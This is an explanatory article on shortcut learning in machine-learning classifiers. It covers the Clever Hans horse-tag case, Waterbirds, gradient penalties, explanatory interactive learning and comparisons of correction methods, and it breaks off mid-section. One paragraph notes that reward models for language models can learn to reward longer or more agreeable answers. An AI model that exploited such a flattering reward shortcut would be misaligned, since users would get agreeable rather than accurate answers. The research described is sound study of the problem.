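# Using logical rules and human feedback to stop machine-learning models relying on spurious correlations

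## What is a spurious correlation, and why can more knowledge help where more data may not?

Machine-learning models learn to classify by fitting patterns in labelled examples, and some of these patterns have nothing to do with the task. A *spurious correlation* is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in the task itself. A *shortcut* is a spuriously correlated feature that a model uses to make its predictions. A model with a shortcut can score well on routine tests and then fail once the feature changes. People can use their knowledge of the task to address this, either by writing it down as logical rules that training must respect or by inspecting and correcting explanations of the model's predictions.

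A well-documented case concerns photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images in twenty categories. One was an older design that summarises local image patterns as a long list of numbers and fits a linear classifier to them. The other was a deep neural network first trained on a larger and more varied image collection. On horses, average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the horse pictures above the rest, was 80.45% for the older design and 81.60% for the network, with no statistically significant difference. The older design trailed by twelve points over all twenty categories, so in hindsight its similar score on horses might have prompted a closer look.

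The researchers then mapped which pixels each model relied on. The network relied on the horse and rider, while the older model relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the older model no longer classified it as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the network's output. These edits are stronger evidence than the map because they show that changing the suspected feature changes the answer. The tag had been in a standard benchmark for almost a decade before anyone noticed it.

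Researchers call this the *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. According to the Bernstein Network (2019), a German neuroscience organisation, Hans got 90 per cent of his sums right by picking up on the questioner's reaction. He could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, treats "Clever Hans behaviour" as another name for using a shortcut.

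Their survey also formalizes the definition. A subset of the input features is relevant, meaning that a correct solution is supposed to use it. Any correlation between the label and a feature outside that subset is spurious, even if it is perfect. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, as when waterbirds spend more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when a signature appears only on one photographer's pictures. But whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. If the task were to sort the same photographs by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The pixels and labels would be the same, so we cannot use any statistic computed from them to distinguish the two tasks.

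### A worked example

Suppose a training set holds 500 photographs of waterbirds, 490 on water and 10 on land, and 500 of landbirds, 490 on land and 10 on water. A model that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, gets 980 of 1,000 new photographs from the same source right, a score of 98%.

A *shifted test set* is test data designed to remove or reverse the spurious correlation. If 250 of the 1,000 test images show each combination of bird and background, the background carries no information about the bird, and the model gets 500 right, as it would by guessing. If the correlation is reversed, with 98% of the birds on the wrong background, the model's accuracy drops to 2%.

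| Group | Ordinary test set | Balanced shifted test set | Accuracy of the background-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 490 | 250 | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 250 | 0% |
| Landbird on land | 490 | 250 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 10 | 250 | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 50% | |

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst. Here it is 0%, both for waterbirds on land and for landbirds on water. A second model that uses only the bird, not the background, scores 97% on the ordinary test, on the shifted test and in every group. Anyone who chose between the two models by their ordinary test scores would choose the wrong one.

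Real networks usually mix the two kinds of evidence. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset of this kind, called Waterbirds, by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds, with 95% of each training class on the matching one. A standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy, weighted to match the skewed training data, but only 60.0% on the worst group. It had classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it was still unreliable on new birds on the wrong background. When the researchers trained the same kind of network with a much heavier penalty on large weights, average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%.

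### Why more data from the same source may not help

More data may not help when a spurious correlation is perfect. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these images correctly: judge by shape, judge by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape. A million more images made the same way would fit all three rules just as well. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut. An assumption that a person had built into the architecture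 would have ruled out the position rule.

At 98%, the training set contains 20 exceptions, so a perfect bird recogniser scores two points higher than a model that uses only the background. In principle, training should therefore favour the bird recogniser, but this advantage is easily lost. Steinmann and colleagues list the usual reasons: the shortcut is often simpler to learn than the intended feature, the intended feature may be noisier, and a large network can memorise examples that do not fit. A network that uses the background and memorises the 20 exceptions gets all 1,000 training images right, so its training score is the same as the perfect bird recogniser's.

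D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They tested this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of clinical risk from health records. Models that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, performed equally well on ordinary tests but differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. Whether a model relies on a particular shortcut can therefore depend partly on chance, because another run of the same code on the same data may produce a model that relies on something else.

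D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the shortcut improves the model's score. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A doctor's suspicion may rest on information that is not in the photograph, so the ink can provide evidence that the visible skin does not. The most accurate model for that dataset therefore has to use the ink. More photographs from the same clinics would only confirm that the ink helps predict cancer, but the ink will be missing when the model has to assess lesions that no doctor has marked.

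A model can give up the shortcut and keep its ordinary test accuracy if the training procedure is merely underspecified. When the failure is structural, however, ordinary accuracy has to fall, because the model is giving up information that did predict the label in that data. In that case, a lower score on the usual test does not mean the correction failed.

More data does not reliably solve the problem either. A million bird photographs collected in the same way would contain 20,000 exceptions, and the background-only model would still score 98%. The extra exceptions might help a network, but another result from Sagawa and colleagues gives reason for doubt. They trained a network to tell blond from dark hair on 162,770 photographs of celebrities, in which hair colour is correlated with gender. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 examples, about 25 times as many as the waterbirds on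 land. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. The two tasks differ too much for a controlled comparison, but 1,387 counterexamples were clearly not enough to prevent the problem here.

Adding data from new sources can even create a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from several hospitals. The model could identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. It could therefore predict pneumonia reasonably well without learning much about the disease, and it did badly on scans from new hospitals.

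More data can still help. Photographs of waterbirds on land would help a great deal, but somebody has to know to vary the background. Broad prior training can help too. Lapuschkin and colleagues credit the larger image collection for their network's attention to horses instead of copyright tags. However, the same network recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips of padding that the researchers' software had added to make the pictures square. The newer practice of training large image models without labels does not eliminate the effect either. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports that its scientists found it in several widely used models of this kind, and that common benchmarks do not detect it.

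Validation data, which developers hold back to choose between models and settings, may not reveal a spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a random split copies the correlation into the held-back data, so the score stays high until deployment. Measuring accuracy separately for each group helps only partly, because some groups may have very few examples. If a developer holds back 200 of the 1,000 bird photographs, about two will show a waterbird on land, and with two photographs, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their validation set, which they could do because they had made the pictures themselves. They warn that in practice the validation set might be as skewed as the training set, which would make the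 choice of settings noisier.

### How people supply the missing knowledge

Before anybody can correct a model's evidence, they need some view of it. The most common one is an *attribution map*, an explanation that scores each part of an input by its importance to the prediction. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap laid over the image. In the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used, layer-wise relevance propagation, the computation starts from the model's output and works backwards through the layers, dividing the output among the units that contributed to it until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the output:

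R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Here f(x) is the model's score for, say, "horse" on the image x, and R₁ to R_d are the shares of that score assigned to the image's d pixels. If the score is 10 and the pixels of the copyright tag account for 7 of it, the tag dominated that prediction by this method's measure. Sensitivity analysis instead measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, and it can give a different result for the same network. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tracked networks learning the video game Breakout, relevance propagation showed the tunnel at the edge of the brick wall growing in importance as the networks learned to dig it, while the sensitivity maps showed no response there.

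A person who sees such a map can respond by drawing a mask. A *rationale* is the part of an input that a person marks as the proper evidence for the label, and for an image it is often an outline around the object. The photographs used to make Waterbirds already come with an outline of each bird. People can instead mask a region that the model should ignore, but this can leave other shortcuts available. Much of the rest of the horse collection showed riding competitions, and on those pictures the older classifier relied on the hurdles. A mask over the copyright tag would leave the hurdles available, whereas an outline around the horse would exclude both. Steinmann and colleagues warn that removing one known shortcut can push a model towards another that nobody has identified. Even a good outline restricts only where the evidence lies, so a model could still rely on a colour cast over the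 whole photograph, because the cast also covers the object.

People can label concepts as well as regions. A *concept* is a property with a human name, such as "webbed feet" or "red light", that a model computes on the way to its answer. If someone labels a set of bird photographs for webbed feet, a model can learn to detect the feet first, then use them and other concepts to identify the type of bird. A reviewer can then check whether the model found webbed feet in a given picture, which is far easier than judging whether it highlighted the right pixels. But labelling takes effort, and someone has to choose the concepts in advance.

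A *rule* is a logical statement relating concepts, labels or permitted evidence. A person may supply it, or software may extract it from a trained model. Some rules concern outputs. In Waterbirds every mallard counts as a waterbird, so one could require

mallard(x) → waterbird(x)

and penalise any model that answers "mallard" and "landbird" for the same picture. This restricts which answers may occur together and leaves open how the model arrives at them. A model that gave both "mallard" and "waterbird" for every picture of a lake would obey it perfectly.

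Other rules concern the evidence the model uses, such as "No pixel outside the bird may count towards the answer". A computer can check this rule with an attribution map, because R_p should be close to zero for every pixel p outside the bird's outline. Training can then add a penalty whenever it is not. Unlike the mallard rule, this one targets the shortcut directly, but it depends on the map accurately showing what the model uses.

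"Knowledge-informed interpretability" loosely describes several lines of research that use these materials. In *explanatory interactive learning*, a person corrects the model's explanations during training. *Explanation-guided learning* uses rationales, whether or not a person is in the training loop. In *neuro-symbolic models*, a neural network recognises concepts and a separate reasoning part derives the label from them. These lines developed largely separately. Delzer and Bender complain that researchers study the same failure under half a dozen names and mostly cite their own community, which makes it hard to tell whose method is better.

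Most of the work concerns image classifiers, partly because people are good at spotting what is irrelevant in a picture. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes the same problem in reward models, which stand in for human judgement by scoring a language model's answers during training. If people tended to prefer longer or more agreeable answers in the training data, a reward model can learn to reward length and agreement, and there is no obvious region of the text for a person to outline as irrelevant.

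## How is a person's correction turned into a change in the model?

When someone marks the water in a bird photograph as irrelevant, the model doesn't change until a training procedure uses the mark. Researchers mostly use it in one of two ways. One is to add to the training objective a penalty that grows when the model's explanation highlights the marked region. The other is to add copies of the photograph in which the marked region looks different but the label stays the same, so that the region no longer predicts the label. Both methods date from the late 2010s, and newer work still builds on them.

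### The interactive loop

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, built the correction into a repeating loop. They started from *active learning*, in which a model trains on a small set of labelled examples and software then picks further examples for a person to label. In ordinary active learning the person sees only the example, so they cannot tell what the model's predictions depend on. Explanatory interactive learning, or XIL, adds a prediction and an explanation to each round:

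1. The software selects an example from a pool of unlabelled ones, usually one on which the current model is unsure.
2. The model predicts a label.
3. An explanation method picks out the parts of the input that contributed most to the prediction.
4. The person checks the label and the explanation and corrects them where necessary.
5. The software adds the example and the correction to the training set and trains the model again.

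The loop ends when the budget for questions runs out or the model is good enough.

For the third step, Teso and Kersting used LIME, a method that works with any classifier. LIME generates many variations of the example, such as by removing some words or image patches, and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The linear model is limited to a few parts of the input, and the parts with non-zero weights make up the explanation.

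In the fourth step, the person has nothing to do if both the label and the explanation are right. If the label is wrong, they supply the right one and can leave the explanation alone. The new case is a correct label with a wrong explanation, such as "waterbird" because of the water. Here the person marks the offending parts, which gives the set

C = { j : |wⱼ| > 0 and the person believes part j is irrelevant }

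where wⱼ is the weight of part j in LIME's linear model. The condition |wⱼ| > 0 means that people correct only what the explanation shows them. If LIME misses a shortcut, it never enters C, and the update does nothing about it.

### Penalising the explanation

The penalty is older than the loop. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, wanted to train a network to ignore whatever an expert had marked as irrelevant. As their explanation they used the *input gradient*, which scores each input value by how sensitive the output is to it. They trained the network to minimise this loss:

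L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The subscript n indexes the training examples, k the classes and j the input values. The label yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the model's predicted probability that it belongs to that class. The model's weights are denoted θ.

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification. It is small when the model gives the correct labels a high probability, whatever evidence the model uses. The last term penalises large weights, a common way to reduce overfitting.

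The middle term represents the person's correction. The mask A has a 1 for every input value the person marked as irrelevant and a 0 for the rest, so multiplying by A removes the unmarked values from the sum. The term squares the remaining gradients, which pushes both positive and negative ones towards zero. λ₁ controls how much the correction matters compared with getting the labels right. If nobody has annotated an example, its row of A contains only zeros and the example counts in the usual way, so people do not have to annotate the whole training set.

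Ross and colleagues penalise large gradients on the inputs a person marks as irrelevant. They chose not to reward large gradients on relevant inputs because those gradients can rightly be small when the model is far from its decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also chose not to delete the marked inputs, since a person's mask may be imprecise.

Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ₁ when the validation data contain the same shortcut, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are roughly the same size. In their tests, a tenfold error in λ₁ made little difference to accuracy, but when λ₁ was far too high, the model did no better than guessing.

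### The penalty in a classifier with two features

Suppose a classifier identifies waterbirds from two numbers. The first, x₁, measures how much the bird itself looks like a waterbird. The second, x₂, runs from −1 for a land background to 1 for water. The classifier computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives "waterbird" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A person marks the background as irrelevant, so A is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

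With two classes, the sum inside the penalty contains log p and log(1 − p). Their gradients with respect to the background are

∂/∂x₂ log p = w₂(1 − p)

∂/∂x₂ log(1 − p) = −w₂p

and they add up to w₂(1 − 2p). If w₂ = 2 and p = 0.9, this is 2 × (1 − 1.8) = −1.6. Its square is 2.56, so this photograph adds 2.56 λ₁ to the loss.

A typical waterbird on water has x₁ = x₂ = 1. A classifier with w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 2, which relies mostly on the background, gets z = 2.2 and p = 0.9. A classifier with w₁ = 2.2 and w₂ = 0, which uses only the bird, gets the same z and p. The cross-entropy is 0.105 for both, so the label doesn't favour either classifier in training. The term for large weights is slightly smaller for the background classifier, because 0.2² + 2² is 4.04 and 2.2² is 4.84. But the penalty is 2.56 λ₁ for the background classifier and zero for the bird classifier. If the same bird stands on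 land, x₂ is −1, and the background classifier's probability for "waterbird" falls to 0.14, while the bird classifier's stays at 0.9.

To balance the terms on this photograph, λ₁ would have to be about 0.04. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments because that made the terms similar in size on their data.

The penalty is zero at p = 0.5 however large w₂ is, even though p is most sensitive to the background at that point. Its gradient is w₂p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and only 0.18 at p = 0.9. This hardly matters in this small model, because all photographs share the same w₂ and the penalty on confident predictions will reduce it. But a classifier can also avoid the penalty by answering 0.5 to everything, which helps explain why too large a λ₁ leads to guessing.

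The blind spot comes from summing over the classes. Ross and colleagues also tried penalising only the predicted class, which in this example would give a penalty of 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.04 at p = 0.9. The two versions performed about equally well in their experiments, but the sum gave slightly more stable results, so they kept it.

### What the penalty achieved in its first tests

Ross and colleagues' main test was Decoy MNIST, a version of a standard collection of handwritten digits with a small grey square added to a random corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images, so this is a shifted test set. Their network reached 96% test accuracy on the original digits. On Decoy MNIST, it reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test set. After they included the squares in the mask and trained with the penalty,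 test accuracy returned to its level on the original digits.

The researchers had drawn the squares in this experiment themselves and could generate perfect masks, and no person looked at an explanation. Most of the evidence on XIL comes from *simulated users* like this, meaning software that generates feedback from stored masks.

They also built a set of tiny coloured images in which two rules separated the classes equally well. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle all had different colours, while images in the other class had neither property. The network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers masked the corners, it learned the other rule. This took masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of the masked images.

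This result is more informative than the recovery on Decoy MNIST because the labels had no errors for the mask to fix. The mask added information that the labels lacked, as a correction must when a spurious correlation is perfect.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a method for cases where nobody knows what to mask. They train a model, mask the inputs with the largest gradients, train another model under that mask, and repeat. An expert can then inspect the resulting models and choose one. On Decoy MNIST, the second model matched the accuracy for the original digits. By the last round, though, some of the models were using the grey squares again, so someone still has to know which model to keep.

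### Adding altered copies

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, changes the training data rather than the loss. For each part of an example that the person has marked, the software adds a few copies of the example to the training set. It replaces the marked part in each copy with random values, an alternative value, or the same part of another training example from the same class. The label and everything else stay the same. The model then trains on the copies as it does on any other example.

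In the two-feature classifier, a copy of the waterbird photograph might have x₂ = −1 and keep the label "waterbird". The background classifier gives this copy a probability of 0.14, so its cross-entropy is 1.95, compared with 0.105 on the original. The bird classifier's cross-entropy is 0.105 on both. The ordinary loss is now lower for the bird classifier, without an added penalty or a gradient computed with respect to the input.

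Teso and Kersting give a more general argument for linear classifiers that separate the classes with the widest possible margin. If two copies differ only in the background and both lie exactly on the margin, they must have the same score. Then w₂ times the difference between their backgrounds must be zero, so w₂ must be zero. With only a few copies, this holds approximately.

Replacing the spurious part of an example with the same part from another example of its class would do little against a perfect spurious correlation. If every waterbird is pictured on water, for instance, the new background would also be water. Using random values instead avoids this problem.

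On a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Teso and Kersting's network reached 48% accuracy on the shifted test set without corrections. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised this to 82%, and adding five raised it to 86%. With the gradient penalty instead, the network reached 85%. These corrections also came from a simulated user, who marked every square correctly and completely.

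The type of model can limit what a correction achieves. Teso and Kersting repeated the coloured-image experiment with two linear classifiers. One favoured solutions with few non-zero weights, and the corrections moved it clearly towards whichever rule the researchers chose. The other spread its weight over many features, so it could keep using both rules and the corrections had little effect.

CAIPI works with any model and any explanation method, while the gradient penalty needs a differentiable model. But the penalty doesn't require making and storing copies. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) say in their overview of the field, *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, that training with the penalty is also faster, especially for larger models.

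### Penalising other kinds of explanation

Later methods mostly keep the structure of Ross and colleagues' loss and replace the input gradient with a different explanation.

One replacement is Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer consists of many small maps, each showing where a certain visual pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly the score for the chosen class depends on it, adds the maps together and keeps the positive values. The result is usually easier to read because it concerns larger visual patterns instead of single pixels. It is also coarse, because it must be enlarged to the size of the original image.

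Contextual decomposition follows a marked region through the network's layers and splits the output into a part that comes from the region and a part that comes from the rest of the image. CDEP, a training method based on this split, penalises the region's part. Unlike a gradient at a single pixel, that part can reflect the combined effect of several pixels.

In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) object that input gradients only approximate the model's decision boundary. Their method, RBR, uses *influence functions*, which estimate, without retraining the model, how much a training example contributes to a prediction. According to Teso, Stammer and colleagues, this made the corrections more robust to changes in the model. But RBR requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation and can make training unstable.

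In HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), the person marks the relevant region rather than the irrelevant one, and the loss is smallest when the Grad-CAM map matches that region. This requires the person to know what the right evidence is. A plant scientist may be certain that the dish under a leaf is irrelevant without knowing which part of the leaf shows an early infection.

### The sugar-beet study

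*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of leaf disease in sugar beet. The team cut small discs from the leaves of healthy plants and of plants inoculated with the fungus that causes Cercospora leaf spot. They placed the discs on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than the red, green and blue of an ordinary picture. The dataset has 2,410 samples, 504 healthy and 1,906 inoculated. Only about half of the inoculated samples had visible spots.

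A network trained on the hyperspectral images separated the two classes with 99% accuracy, and a second network, trained on three-colour versions of the same images, reached 89%. (All figures for this study are balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, so guessing scores 50%.) The hyperspectral result was suspiciously good for such a difficult task, so the team checked it with Grad-CAM. The network relied on large areas of the leaf for healthy samples but on the agar for inoculated ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under healthy leaves reflected light differently from the agar under inoculated leaves.

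A plant scientist examined the predictions and explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The team turned her judgement into a mask for every image, with a 1 everywhere outside the leaf, and retrained the networks from the same starting weights with the penalty on Grad-CAM. She gave the correction only once, as a general judgement, and software simulated the rest of the interaction. After retraining, the hyperspectral network's maps highlighted only the leaf, and for inoculated samples they often highlighted the spots.

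Its accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 99% to 95%. Some loss was unsurprising, since the agar helped predict the label in this dataset. For a fairer test, the team replaced the background of the test images with a uniform value, which they calculated in two ways.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average of the non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
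| Background replaced by the average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

With the second replacement, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing, while the corrected one still classified most leaves correctly. This is good evidence that the correction changed what the network used. But the corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may still have relied partly on the agar, or the artificial backgrounds may have been unlike anything in its training data.

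The three-colour network was harder to correct. The team tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none reliably stopped it from using the background across training runs. The small drop in its accuracy, from 89% to 87%, is therefore not evidence that the correction worked. The researchers' explanation is that the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, which the three-colour images do not contain. If the permitted evidence is too weak, penalising the use of forbidden evidence leaves the model with little information on which to base its predictions.

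The same team returned to the horse photographs with the copyright tag and trained a network on five categories from that benchmark. The network learned to use the tag. After they penalised it for relying on the tag's location, the maps no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. They did not report a test on images without the tag, so the evidence that the network really changed is weaker than in the leaf experiment.

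### Explanations and trust

Schramowski and colleagues also tested whether explanations affect people's trust. They recruited 106 people online and showed each of them 30 small black-and-white images, with an AI system's classification and the correct answer for each image. An image was positive if both top corners were white. The system's accuracy rose from 50% in the first ten images to 100% in the last ten. One group saw no explanations, a second saw explanations that settled on the two top corners, and a third saw explanations that settled on the wrong pixels.

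In the groups that saw correct explanations or none, people's trust that the system had learned the correct rule rose significantly as its accuracy improved. In the group that saw wrong explanations, this trust did not rise significantly, even though the system ended with ten correct answers in a row. This group also scored significantly lower than the others on a general trust questionnaire. The team reported no significant difference in trust between the groups with correct explanations and with none.

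An earlier questionnaire by Teso and Kersting, with only 17 students, had more favourable results. When the students saw no explanations, 35% believed that the system had learned the right rule, compared with 65% when they saw correct explanations and 12% when they saw wrong ones. Participants in both studies only watched, so neither study measured whether correcting a model makes people trust it more.

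### How the methods compare

Researchers had tested most of these methods separately, on different data and with different measures. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues compared six of them under the same conditions in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022). They describe each method by how it selects examples, explains predictions, obtains feedback and revises the model. In their experiments, they selected examples at random and took feedback from stored masks, so the methods differed in how they explained predictions and revised the model.

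The experiments used Decoy MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and a set of real skin-lesion photographs, some of which show coloured patches next to the lesion. The skin-lesion test set excluded all images with patches. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs.

| Method | Correction | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without decoy squares | none | 98.8% | 89.1% | not available |
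| Uncorrected model | none | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Ross and colleagues' loss | penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Same loss with Grad-CAM | penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| RBR | penalty using influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | reward for relevant region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
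| CAIPI | altered copies | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

All six methods worked on the dig images. On the clothing images, the original gradient penalty recovered all of the lost accuracy, while HINT recovered none. On the skin lesion images, no method improved accuracy. The reason is unclear because there was no model trained without patches to show how much the shortcut had reduced accuracy.

Friedrich and colleagues also used input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME to measure how much of the marked area each model's attribution maps still highlighted. Training the digit model with the gradient penalty cut the figure from 23% to 0% for input gradients, from 39% to 13% for Grad-CAM and from 60% to 32% for LIME. The penalty therefore eliminated the shortcut from the kind of map it had optimised, but only reduced it in the other two. On the skin lesions, the same penalty cut the input-gradient figure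 from 33% to 17%, but accuracy did not improve. Separate tests are therefore needed to show whether a model with a better map is also a better model.

One experiment used deliberately useless masks, which covered neither the square nor the digit. A sound method should ignore such feedback. Ross and colleagues' loss changed accuracy on the digits by 3 points, and CAIPI changed it by less than 1. But CDEP improved it by 17.8 points, almost as much as the 18.2 points it gained from correct masks, so the improvement can hardly have come from the person's knowledge. RBR's accuracy fell by 22 points on the digits and 37 on the clothing, so a mistaken correction could do serious damage.

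Incomplete masks, which covered only the top half of each square, were less of a problem for the penalties. Friedrich and colleagues describe the results as nearly on par with those for complete masks. That is true in some cases for the digits, where the original loss gained 19.6 points instead of 19.9, but on the clothing it gained 24.2 instead of 31.1. CAIPI was affected most. Its gain on the digits fell from 20 points to 6.7 because half of the square remained in every altered copy.

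The methods also differed in how much feedback they needed. The original loss overcame the shortcut with a few dozen masks, while CAIPI needed considerably more. In a last test, the researchers trained a model normally for 50 passes through the data, until it relied heavily on the squares, and then switched the correction on. The model recovered with four of the six methods, but not with CDEP or RBR. This matters because people usually discover a shortcut after training and may not be able to start again.

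Friedrich and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every measure. The simplest penalty, though, did well in both of their decoy tests, needed few masks and was mostly unaffected by useless ones. The skin photographs give a reason not to rely on it alone. After the researchers penalised the coloured patches, the maps highlighted the dark corners of some images, another shortcut they had not known about. They count this as a benefit because a person can now correct the corners too, but it also means that one round of the loop may not be enough.

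They suggested combining altered copies with a penalty. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) have since tried this in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, using 1,830 photographs of single people labelled as male or female, with each person's outline as simulated feedback. They tested CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a combination of the two in 22 variants. The uncorrected model was 74.6% accurate, and its attribution maps scored 0.32 for overlap with the outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. One variant of the combination raised the overlap to 0.46 with 74.9% accuracy. CAIPI achieved the highest overlap, 0.50, but its accuracy fell to 66.1%.

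Only two of the 22 variants were more accurate than the uncorrected model, and the better one classified only about two more of the 257 test images correctly. The test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so lower accuracy could mean either that a model had stopped using a useful shortcut or that it had become worse at the task. The outlines also included clothing, so a model could match them well and still classify people by what they wore.

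The clearest result concerns the first step of the loop, choosing which examples to correct. Satriani and colleagues compared correcting examples on which the model was unsure with correcting examples it had classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. Correcting the confident examples produced better overlap in all eleven pairs of otherwise identical variants. Active learning normally selects uncertain examples, because labelling them helps most. But a shortcut often produces confident, correct answers, such as "waterbird" for a duck on a lake, so a person who sees only uncertain examples may never get to correct it.

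## Does a better-looking explanation mean the model has dropped the shortcut?

Not necessarily. A correction can move an attribution map onto the right part of an image while the model keeps using the shortcut. A model can also stop using a shortcut while its maps still highlight the wrong region. Researchers therefore need to keep four measurements apart:

- *Plausibility* is how far an explanation agrees with what a person would call the right evidence.
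- *Fidelity*, also called faithfulness, is how far an explanation reflects what the model actually uses.
- *Reliance* is how much the model depends on the shortcut compared with the proper evidence. Researchers can measure it by showing the model each of them alone.
- Accuracy on a shifted test set shows whether the model still works when the shortcut no longer helps.

Plausibility and fidelity describe the explanation, while reliance and shifted accuracy describe the model's behaviour.

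### How a map can improve while the model stays the same

The background classifier from the previous section computed z = 0.2x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ describes the bird and x₂ is 1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose that training replaces the background term 2x₂ with 2 tanh(5x₂). This curve rises steeply around x₂ = 0 but is almost flat near −1 and 1. For photographs with a clear land or water background, the predictions barely change. But because the curve is almost flat at those values, the gradient with respect to the background falls from 2 to about 0.002, while the gradient with respect to the bird is still 0.2.

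The table shows the four measurements for a typical waterbird on water. Each classifier gives this example a probability of 0.90. Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Measurement | Background classifier | Flattened background classifier | Bird classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility: share of the gradient on the bird | 9% | 99% | 100% |
| Fidelity: probability after removing the feature with the largest gradient | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
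| Reliance: probability from the background alone | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Shifted test: probability for the same bird on land | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.90 |

The original background classifier's map is implausible because it highlights the background, but its fidelity is high because removing the background changes the prediction most. The flattened version's map looks almost perfect, but removing the bird hardly affects the prediction, and the classifier still fails on land. Ross and colleagues' penalty falls from 2.56 λ₁ to almost zero, so it no longer steers training towards the bird classifier.

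This example shows that a model can satisfy a penalty on gradients while still relying on the shortcut. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in real networks.

### An experiment with known shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured all four properties on images in which they controlled the shortcut. They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The task was to recognise the clothing, which varied at random in size, rotation and position.

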